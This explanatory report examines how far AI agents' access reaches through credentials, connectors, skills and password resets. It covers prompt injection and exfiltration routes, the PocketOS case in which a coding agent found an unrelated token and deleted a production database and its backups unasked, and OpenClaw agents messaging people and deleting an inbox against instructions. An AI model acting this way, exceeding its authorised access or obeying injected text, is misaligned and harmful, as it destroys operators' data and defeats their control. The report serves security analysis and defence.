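# What Deployed AI Agents Can Reach, and What Their Operators Can See of It

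## What an agent can reach and who can see it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Depending on its tools, it can read and send email, edit files, search the web, run commands on a computer or enter invoices in accounting software. The person or organisation that sets up or runs the agent, called its operator, gives it the access it needs for these tasks. Vendors now sell agents for ordinary office and household work, so many operators have no training in security or software.

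An agent's *reach* is everything it can read, change or send with the accounts, files, tools, network access and credentials open to it, whether or not anyone intended it to have that access. A credential is a password, key, token or logged-in session that a system accepts as proof of authority. The operator's *visibility* is how accurately they can describe the agent's reach and what the agent has done with it. An agent's reach can easily grow beyond what its operator can describe, partly because of how agents work and partly because of how online accounts connect.

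### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts software developer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the open-source personal agents the paper describes, the loop starts with an event, such as a message from the user or a timer. The surrounding program, called the runtime, then combines the agent's standing instructions, its notes from earlier sessions (the memory), descriptions of the available tools and the new request into one text, and passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the output marks the task as finished or the runtime reaches its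 step limit. To put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, an agent goes through the loop at least twice, once to fetch the forecast and once to write the file.

The model affects the outside world only through its tools, and many tools work only with somebody's credentials. Pirch and colleagues class credentials and permissions, like memory, as persistent state, which carries over from one task to the next. An agent given access to a mailbox for a single job in March still has it in October unless someone revokes it.

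The user sees only part of the full transcript, which holds tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate text. How much they see depends on the messaging channel and the settings. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, three had no equivalent of an operating system's logging, and one had a partial equivalent.

### How access arrives

Operators extend an agent's reach most visibly by adding connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as email, calendars or file stores. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands. When adding a connector, the user often clicks "allow" on a screen, which creates an OAuth grant, a standing permission for one service to act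 in the user's account on another. Each grant has a scope, the set of operations it permits, which is usually much broader than the task requires. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a user who wants the agent to add one calendar event but has to give it access to the entire calendar interface, through which it could also read and alter every other event.

An API key is a string of characters that lets one program use another without anybody logging in. People paste these keys into scripts, settings files and spreadsheets. An agent that can read one of these files can read the key, even if the file has nothing to do with its task.

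An agent that drives a web browser may not need a key. If the browser has an open session with a service, the service treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. The agent also sees the whole page, as Sharma and Grossman point out, including appointments the user didn't ask about. An open session can give less access than a full login, since some services ask for the password again before changing it. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people's online accounts link up, therefore treats open sessions and full logins as separate kinds of access.

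An agent can also inherit access by running under a person's account. Without further restrictions, an agent that an employee starts on a work laptop can open whatever the employee can open, including network drives. No consent screen appears, because the operating system does not distinguish between the employee and a program the employee started.

Access also grows after set-up. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that outsiders publish for download. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer more than a million of them. The model chooses which tools to call while using a skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time. *SkillScope* (2026), a measurement of published skills, found that they commonly gathered more information than the task needed and, slightly more often, carried out operations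 it did not require.

### Four lists that operators confuse

When an operator says what an agent "has access to", they may mean any of four lists. The *intended* list is what the operator meant to give the agent. The *granted* list is what the settings permit. The *reachable* list is everything the agent could actually do, and the *used* list is what it has done so far.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a case in which the lists differ. A coding assistant is connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories, and the user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository. The intended list is the two read-only tools this task requires. But the user has connected the assistant with an older type of access token whose scope covers repositories in general, so the granted list has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can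 access. If the assistant does only what the user asked, the used list has two tools. The reachable list contains everything granted, and if any of those repositories holds a key to something else, it also contains whatever that key opens. Parkinson and colleagues call the reachable list *effective authority* and define it as the set of operation–resource pairs (writing to one repository, say) that an agent can bring about at a given moment, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach".

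The lists are also found in different places. Intentions are in someone's memory or, at best, in a policy document. Grants are on settings pages, usually one per service. Use is recorded in logs, if the agent keeps any. An operator has to work out the reachable list, because no single settings page can show it.

Software can hold far more permissions than it uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Both figures describe conventional software in settings where administrators at least had the tools to check. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the excess persists because the holders never use most of it, so it causes no noticeable trouble.

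A short list of what an agent has used is therefore weak evidence that it can reach little. The agent may also hold two kinds of surplus access. *CreepScope* (2026) separately measures access that no task ever required and access that stayed in place after the task that required it. Operators can fix the first by granting less access and the second by revoking access on time.

An agent's past use of its access also does not limit what it will use later. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Six of them picked a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Even GPT-5.2 picked more powerful tools more often as failures accumulated, going from 5 times at the outset to 13 and then 35. An agent may therefore leave some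 of its access unused for months, then use it when an ordinary tool fails.

The classic remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. Careful configuration can achieve this for a program with one job, but a general-purpose agent's tasks vary. Parkinson and colleagues note that in the GitHub case, the user may next want the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and may then turn to another repository. Permissions broad enough for all of these tasks give the agent more access than it needs for each one, while narrow permissions force it to stop and ask. Several research groups have proposed access-control systems that adjust permissions for each task. Sharma and Grossman, who built one, call access control "necessary but insufficient" because their software enforces the permissions it receives, but somebody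 still has to choose the right ones.

### How reach compounds

Credentials give access to systems, which often contain further credentials. Hammann and colleagues map these links in an *account access graph*, where the points are accounts, devices and credentials, and an arrow means that one gives access to another. An arrow may be enough on its own or may work only in combination with others, as when a login requires both a password and a code from a phone. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses graphs of this kind to score accounts. A login that requires several proofs at once gets the score of the strongest, while a login that lets the user choose between alternatives gets the score of the weakest. Account recovery counts as an alternative, so an account with a long password and recovery by email is only as hard to enter as the mailbox.

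Giving an agent access to a user's mailbox can therefore also give it access to the user's other accounts. Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025), in *The 2FA Illusion*, tested logins and password resets at 50 major websites between August and October 2024. Control of the user's email was enough to enter an account at 44 of the 49 sites that allow login with a single proof of identity (89.8%). With two-factor login switched on, which requires a second proof besides the password, email alone was still enough at 6 of 33 sites (18.2%). This happens when a site requires a password and an emailed code but also lets users reset the password through an emailed link.

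The procedure below illustrates how an operator could estimate reach. It uses the idea of the access graph and is not an established audit method.

1. Write down every resource the agent can open at the start.
2. Search those resources for credentials. Count anything that can *obtain* a credential, such as a mailbox that receives password resets.
3. Add every system that those credentials open, within their scope. If a system demands two proofs, add it only when both are to hand.
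4. Return to step 2 with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing new.

The procedure must end, because any firm has a finite number of systems. It produces the smallest list that includes the starting resources and everything that credentials on the list can reach.

In an invented example, the owner of a garden-design firm with five staff wants an agent to sort enquiries and file documents. The owner gives it access to the office mailbox and one shared folder. The agent can also browse the web and run small scripts.

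| Round | System the agent can open | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Office mailbox | The owner's grant |
| Start | Shared folder | The owner's grant |
| 1 | Website hosting account | A password in a spreadsheet in the folder |
| 1 | Accounting service | An API key in an old script in the folder |
| 1 | Supplier's ordering site | A password reset by email |
| 1 | Domain registrar, which controls the firm's web and email addresses | A password reset by email |
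| 1 | A client's project folder | A sharing link in an old message |
| 2 | Customer database | A password in the website's settings file |
| 2 | Card-payment service | A key in the same settings file |
| 2 | New mail to the staff's own addresses | The registrar account, which can redirect the firm's mail |
| 3 | Payroll service | A password reset to the bookkeeper's address |
| 3 | Newsletter service | A password reset to a designer's address |

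A fourth round adds no new systems. The agent still can't reach the bank, because both the login and the reset process require a code from the owner's phone. The procedure finds twelve systems in total, although the owner would name only two if asked for a list.

How these numbers change matters more than the numbers themselves, which are invented. If the owner makes the shared folder read-only, the count stays at twelve, because an agent that can read a key can use it elsewhere. If the registrar instead requires a phone code for logins and resets, as the bank does, the agent can no longer reach four systems: the registrar, the redirected mail, payroll and the newsletter. Deleting the spreadsheet of passwords, which looks like the obvious first repair, changes nothing if the hosting company also sends its resets to the office mailbox.

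*ResidualAuth* (2026) formalises that last point by comparing two set-ups. In the first, an owner authorises two parties, *a* and *b*. In the second, the owner does the same, and *a* has also separately authorised *b*. The same parties have access in both. If the owner then revokes its own authorisation of *b*, *b* loses access in the first set-up but keeps it through *a* in the second. So even with a complete and correct list of who can reach what, an operator cannot predict what a revocation will achieve without also knowing the routes by which each party has access.

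A count of this kind overstates some things. It describes what an agent could do, but an agent with a filing job has no reason to reset the payroll password. Keys also expire, and some websites run extra checks on unfamiliar logins, which Wang and colleagues left out of their tests. The count also misses whatever the person doing the search overlooks. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people about their own accounts and drew a graph for each person, with between 30 and 59 points. All 20 had an incomplete view of their set-up. One said on seeing the graph that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". The sample was small and young, but 16 participants studied computer science or took an interest in information security. The owner of a small firm is therefore unlikely to do better, and has four colleagues' accounts to think about too.

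### Instructions from strangers

Wide reach matters more because an agent may act on instructions that didn't come from its operator. Agents read emails, documents and web pages, much of which is *untrusted input*, content that someone other than the operator may have written. *Prompt injection* is text in untrusted input that the agent treats as an instruction. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's request and a stranger's web page end up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where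 they came from.

All four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. Developers often add a warning to the standing instructions, telling the model to ignore commands in the material it reads. But the warning is only more text, and later text can override it. The outcome also varies from run to run, so an agent that ignored a hostile message once may act on it the next time. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its vendor forbids.

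Defences have improved. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, his running notes on the subject, Willison discusses a test that the AI company Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent, which ran in a mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks. The result is strong, but it covers only one product and 72 attack scenarios. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he did not see how any version of the mode could stop.

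An injected instruction does the most damage to privacy when three conditions hold together, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker could have written;
- it has some way to send data out.

Security researchers call this theft exfiltration. The conditions for it are easy to meet. A mailbox satisfies two of them, since it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. The third, a way to send data out, doesn't require the ability to send email. Loading an image or opening a web page also sends a request to an outside server, and the address in that request can contain stolen text. An attacker can also use an agent's access to a mailbox to get into the owner's other accounts. Willison imagines an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete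 them. The attacker requests the resets, so the agent doesn't need a browser.

Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger is a property of what an agent holds at the same time, "not of any single call". Reading an email and opening a web page are each harmless, so a system that checks each action in isolation can approve every step of a theft. What an agent has read stays in its working text after the access ends, so disconnecting the mailbox halfway through a session does not return the agent to its state before it read the mail. In the system they propose, a session that has accessed private data counts as holding it until the agent discards that text.

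Suppose the owner of the garden-design firm has heard of the three conditions, so they stop the agent from sending email and limit its browser to sites the firm does business with. The owner concludes that the agent still has access to private data and strangers' messages but has no way to send data out. That is correct for the granted list but wrong for the reachable list, because the accounting service can email an invoice with a free-text note to any address, and the hosting account can publish a page for anyone to read. The firm does business with both sites, and the agent can find the credentials for both in the shared folder.

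Operators can't easily avoid this mistake by thinking harder about the known list. One example of each condition is enough to establish that all three hold, but to establish that one fails, an operator has to know that nothing within the agent's reach satisfies it. The operator can't learn that from a partial list, however carefully someone has checked each item.

An operator doesn't need to know as much to cut off a channel from outside the model. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove, and he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT. The mode became available in June 2026 and limits outbound network requests by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. If such a block covers every channel, it works even when the owner doesn't know about the key in the old script. It doesn't remove the injection itself, and OpenAI warns that hostile text in a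 file or a stored web page can still affect the accuracy of the answer.

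## The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the reservations, payments and vehicle records of car rental firms. In late April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had attacked the company. The agent used a credential that PocketOS had stored in one of its own files, and nobody at the company knew how much it permitted.

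Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X about a day after the deletion. His account dates the deletion to 24 April, since he describes a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives the 24th. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

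### From a staging task to a deleted database

PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's customers used the production environment, while its developers tested changes in a separate staging environment. Railway keeps a database on a *volume*, which works like a disk attached to a server.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed an API token for PocketOS's Railway account to do this, so it looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service.

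The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the token, an operation named volumeDelete and the ID of the production volume. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The ID is a string of letters and digits, and the request did not name an environment, so a person glancing at the command could not have told which database it would delete.

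Crane alerted Railway's chief executive and its head of solutions within ten minutes. The chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup, so when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, its customers had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

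On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the recovery "apparently" complete, while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) said Railway had recovered a more recent backup. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, but not whether the recovered data came from them. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, so some of the data Crane believed lost may have survived the deletion.

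### What PocketOS did not know

PocketOS knew that the token existed, because Crane had made it, but had not considered that the agent could read it. According to PC Gamer, Crane later told critics that the mistake was "having a production key on our computer", but still found it "mind-boggling" that the agent had got hold of the key. Yet coding agents commonly inherit their user's access. In a product announcement a week before the deletion, Railway (2026) had advertised this as a convenience, explaining that its own command-line agent used the developer's token and could therefore do "anything you can do and nothing more".

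Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. Cursor also recommended human approval for privileged operations and offered a planning mode meant to keep the agent read-only until the user approved. These measures all concern what an agent does, and none would have shown PocketOS which of its files contained keys. A search of the developer's folders for the word "token", or for the format of Railway's tokens, would probably have found the file in a few minutes.

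A second gap concerned the token's scope. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew a token made for managing domains could delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. A 2025 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* partly covered this, explaining that a token not tied to a team can access all of the user's resources, while a project token works in only one environment of one project. Crane's statement that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning unrestricted, is therefore too strong.

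But he was right that choosing a token type did not let him choose which operations the token could perform. The types differ in where a token works. A project token for staging could not have touched the production database. PocketOS, however, wanted the token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the production environment, the token would have needed access to it. Railway's documentation describes no way to let such a token change domains without also letting it delete volumes. Only OAuth offered finer permissions, and Railway intended it for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

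Other customers had also misunderstood the token types. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a thread on Railway's support forum from around January 2026, the user jjao could not get some commands to run. jjao was advised to replace a token for one workspace (a group of projects) with a token for the whole account. This worked, and jjao admitted not realising that the two were different. The exchange also illustrates how people end up with excessive access when they switch from a narrow token to a broad one to get rid of an error.

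Customers had asked Railway for safer tokens. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether Railway offered read-only tokens. The answer was that a token inherits the permissions of the user who creates it, so a customer could invite a second user with a restricted role and use that user's token. Another customer later asked in the same thread for a proper read-only token for work with AI agents.

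PocketOS could have safely checked how broad its token's access was. Railway's *Public API* includes a test query that returns the account holder's name and email address. The query works with an account token and fails with a workspace or project token, so a successful reply would have shown that the token covered the whole account. It would not have shown that the token could delete volumes. To learn that, someone would have had to read the API's list of operations, which Railway also makes available, and recognise that volumeDelete applied to production.

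PocketOS also did not know that its backups would disappear along with the database. Before the incident, Railway's *Backups* already included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in a list at the bottom of the page. Well before the deletion, at least one customer, tlonny, worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping the production volume and losing the backups too. Another forum user recommended keeping a copy outside Railway.

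Railway's dashboard gave a misleading impression of how permanent a deletion was. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway emailed a link for restoring it and waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had used volumeDelete to fix a conflict between two volumes and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and pointed to the warning in the API documentation. By antjanlaban's account, a person made the mistake. The flaw in the interface did not depend on AI, although an agent that can find a token and write the request in seconds makes it easier to run into.

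The employee's reply did not mention Railway's off-site disaster backups. Customers could therefore trust backups that a deletion would remove, and not know about copies that might survive it. An operator would have discovered the first error by creating a test volume, backing it up, wiping it and looking for the backup. An even simpler check is to ask which copy would remain if the Railway account vanished. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

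### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed both vendors but considered Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were part of the platform's design and affected every customer with production data. Critics replied that PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could find it. Crane accepted that this was a mistake but compared the missing safeguards to missing airbags in a car. On this view, a driver who causes an accident can still complain that the airbags they paid for didn't exist.

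The agent's conduct is hard to defend, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but it is less clear that it broke a specific rule. The instruction Crane quotes prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A sensible employee would have applied the rule's purpose to the deletion, but software that enforced the rule literally would have allowed it. Crane concluded more broadly that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be in the token system and the API.

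Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, put more responsibility on whoever supplied the access. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), he argued that the agent had "guessed wrong with root access" and asked why anyone would give an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. His company sells security products, which may colour his view, but his point about access is sound regardless. PocketOS did not knowingly give the agent those credentials, though his question assumes it did. It had stored a credential for one purpose and did not realise that the agent also had access to it.

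Abdelwahab partly defended the old design, which required no confirmation. Railway's API had always carried out whatever an authenticated caller requested, and customers' automated deployment scripts relied on this. Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as approval by text message or email. Typing the volume's name, which Crane also suggested, would be a weak barrier because an agent could do it too. Approval by email works only if the agent has no access to the mailbox.

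Railway instead chose to delay permanent deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted in the dashboard already did. Existing scripts can continue to work, and an owner has two days to notice a mistake, which would have been ample time for PocketOS. A delay helps less when nobody looks at the deleted data until the end of the month.

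Railway also postponed the deletion of the backups themselves and later stated in its database guide that backups do not protect against deleting the volume. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and promised to review it. The token in this case was long-lived and had the maximum access available, a problem that recurs with the agents companies build for themselves. Railway still had no read-only option by August 2026, according to the pinned answer to dimau's request for one in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*.

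Abdelwahab recommended connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent may access. He added that the server's fixed set of tools made it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That could be true only of an agent with no other tools. The PocketOS agent could read files and run commands, and connecting it to the MCP server would not have removed the old token from the disk. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it knew of no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

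### How strong the evidence is

Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the central facts: an agent used a locally stored token with account-wide access to delete a production volume, and the API carried out the request immediately. Railway could see the request arrive at its servers, but not the staging task, the credential mismatch or the search through PocketOS's files. The evidence for those comes from Crane, who was writing during a crisis, was angry with both vendors and had already contacted lawyers.

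The explanation of why the agent acted is weaker still. Crane asked the agent afterwards, and headlines called its answer a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the principles it had violated. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model writes such an explanation as it writes any other answer, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, and asking it to account for a disaster tends to produce an apology. The guess about staging is plausible, but the text is not a record of what led to the deletion request.

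A complete log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence. It could show whether the agent searched for credentials or came across the token while looking for something else, and where it got the volume's ID. It might also show whether Cursor requested approval for the command. Crane's article reproduces the request and the explanation but not the log, and Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without approval.

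Before anything went wrong, the agent already had access to a token that could delete the database. If it had followed a stranger's instructions in a web page or downloaded file, it could have used the same token to carry them out. Nobody has reported that the agent read any hostile text, so the case is not evidence of how often agents obey such instructions.

An attacker might also have wanted to steal passwords rather than delete data. A token with full access to the account gives access to the settings of its services, where developers commonly keep passwords for other systems, and an agent can use those passwords to get into those systems too. Railway lets customers restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but this doesn't help if a password has been stolen.

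## OpenClaw and personal agents installed by non-specialists

PocketOS was a software company whose staff could have found the stray token with a text search. OpenClaw offers comparable access to people who may never have typed a command. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, was briefly called Moltbot, and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub (roughly, bookmarks) by August 2026. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people write about OpenClaw on Reddit. One user it quotes had no coding knowledge and wanted OpenClaw to open programs and search the web. Another was getting their agent a phone number and a debit card.

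### What an installation can reach

OpenClaw's core is its gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background and connects chat apps to the language model and its tools. According to the developers' security guide of May 2026, the assistant can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read and write files, use network services and, once the user links WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. It can also control a browser, where the user may already be logged in to other sites, and schedule jobs that continue after the conversation ends.

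OpenClaw stores its credentials in ordinary files in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The folder contains the WhatsApp login, the credentials for the language model and transcripts of past sessions, and its settings file can also hold tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack. The developers advise users to restrict who can read this folder, but an agent that can open any file in the user's account can still read it. If the user also connects a mailbox, the agent may be able to reset the passwords of other accounts.

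By default, an agent with the messaging tool can write to people on a different chat service from the one where the request arrived, according to OpenClaw's *Security* as of October 2026. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram. The user said it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram, "which I didn't give permission to". An Instagram session left open in the browser would explain the Instagram messages, but that is a guess.

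### What set-up decides

A newcomer usually starts with a set-up wizard. According to OpenClaw's reference page, its steps cover the language model, the folder where the agent works, the gateway, the chat apps, the background service, a health check and skills. The user can choose QuickStart, which fills in the defaults, or Advanced, which gives full control. The table combines the wizard's settings with those in the developers' security pages from March to October 2026.

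| Setting | Default on an ordinary computer | In the wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect to the gateway | Programs on the same computer that have an automatically generated token | QuickStart fills it in |
| Who can instruct the agent by WhatsApp or Telegram | Senders on an approved list | Part of the chat-app set-up |
| Which tools the agent has | A set that includes files and commands | QuickStart fills it in |
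| Whether the agent asks before running a command | No | No step listed |
| Whether commands run in a sandbox, walled off from the rest of the computer | No | No step listed |
| Whether the agent can write to people on other chat services | Yes, if it has the messaging tool | No step listed |

The wizard therefore covers who may talk to the agent, but has no step for what the agent may do without asking. The developers chose this on purpose. They call running commands without approval "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assume that one trusted person is using the agent on their own machine. That assumption applies to the person giving instructions, but not to the material the agent reads. The same guide acknowledges that prompt injection "is not solved" and can happen even if only the owner can message the agent.

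OpenClaw's defaults can also change between versions. In version 2026.3.2, new local set-ups got a tool profile called "messaging". By version 2026.3.13 the default was "coding", which OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS App)* describes as keeping file and command tools while being more limited than the unrestricted profile. Users who had already set a profile kept it. Two people who accepted every default in the same month could therefore end up with agents of quite different reach.

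Users choose which computer to run OpenClaw on before they start the setup wizard. One user wrote on Reddit that they had put it on a rented server so that it couldn't get at their files. For agents that a team shares, the developers recommend a dedicated machine and browser profile with no personal Apple or Google account signed in. Someone who installs OpenClaw on the family laptop does the opposite, perhaps without realizing they had a choice.

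### Was the gateway open to the internet?

Anyone who can log in to the gateway can control the agent. A Reddit user in the study by Ma and colleagues wrote that the default configuration binds the gateway to 0.0.0.0, meaning it accepts connections from every network the computer is on. The unofficial OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist* repeats the claim and says that at least 1,987 installations are visible on the public internet.

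The official documents contradict this for ordinary computers. The wizard's default in March 2026 was loopback, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The security guide gave the same default in May, and so did its successor in October. These documents don't establish how the first versions behaved in January and February, when the warnings began to circulate, so the developers may have replaced an open default early on. Counts of exposed gateways can't show whether they did, because an owner can also open a gateway by changing the settings.

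The claim is correct for some installation routes. OpenClaw's container images, ready-made packages that people often run on servers, still accepted outside connections by default in October 2026, and the developers tell operators to add authentication. Hosting companies add their own settings. The quick start from E2B, which rents isolated environments for running agents, opens the gateway to the network and turns off its device checks. If the customer hasn't supplied a token, the sample code uses one printed in the instructions. E2B recommends restoring the checks after testing, but a beginner whose agent already works could easily skip that step.

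By May 2026 the gateway refused all connections unless the operator had configured a valid login method, so an open port didn't by itself give strangers the "full access" the Reddit user feared. Loopback protects less than it seems to, because the owner's web browser runs on the same computer. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in earlier versions that leaked the gateway token when the owner clicked a malicious link, which let an attacker take over the agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by the firm Oasis Security that a web page could hijack a local agent during ordinary browsing.

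### Skills written by strangers

The wizard's last step offers skills, most of which come from outsiders through a store called ClawHub. OpenClaw also accepts plugins, which run inside the gateway, so a malicious plugin starts with the gateway's access. OpenClaw scans plugins for dangerous code before installing them and blocks those with critical findings. Skills are harder to check because the harmful part may be a paragraph of plain English. The agent can also install skills itself, as Pirch and colleagues point out, so its owner may not have chosen all of them.

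Estimates of how many skills are unsafe depend heavily on the test. Wang, Ba and colleagues cite a count by the network company Cisco, in which 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, and it doesn't imply that the skill's author meant harm. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the flagged skills, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. The scanners disagree partly because they check for different things. VirusTotal looks for bundled malware, while SkillSpector looks for risky meaning in the instructions. A single scanner's result is therefore weak evidence of whether a skill is safe or dangerous.

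### What users report

Ma and colleagues used language models to find first-person accounts among about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026, and to label each one with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved and whether the value was met. This left 73,093 posts. The value was met in 44.4% of posts about what the agent could access and who controlled that access, compared with 54.6% overall.

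Exposure to risk was the most common outcome in this group, appearing in 719 of the 2,425 posts that mentioned an outcome. Users mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Users in this group who described useful work had typically set limits beforehand, such as using a model on their own computer for internal data.

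These two findings come from one researcher's reading of 20 excerpts for each outcome, not from all 73,093 posts. The risk label covered both harm that had happened and harm that users clearly anticipated, so the count of 719 does not separate the two. The study also does not establish that the limits made the runs useful, because a person who thinks about access before starting may also give clearer instructions.

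Akhond and colleagues looked specifically for security problems. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 subreddits between January and July 2026 and had two language models screen them. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. Human reviewers read these and kept 162, along with 1,787 comments. The researchers also took 358 reports labelled as security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. They made 521 matches between the problems and a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

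Problems with access, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the matches. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, injection (including prompt injection) 16.7%, and poorly protected passwords and keys 6.7%. A match means somebody described a weakness of that type. The researchers did not verify that an attacker could exploit it. The comments also contained 543 pieces of practical advice, most often to limit the agent's access (27%) or to isolate it (17%).

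To see whether the screening had missed anything, they also checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. The true miss rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean 300 missed posts in a pool of 20,000, nearly twice as many as the study kept. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

Neither study can be used to estimate what share of OpenClaw users come to harm, because people choose whether to post, and those with a striking failure or a strong opinion have more reason to. Some also post repeatedly. Posts record what people believe, and a belief can be right for one kind of installation and wrong for another, as with the claim about the open gateway. Posts are least informative about problems that users can't see. Missing logs and similar weaknesses in monitoring made up only 3.5% of the matches in the study by Akhond and colleagues, but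 people who don't know that their agent has read a file of passwords can't post about it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that she had told her OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had close to 10 million views.

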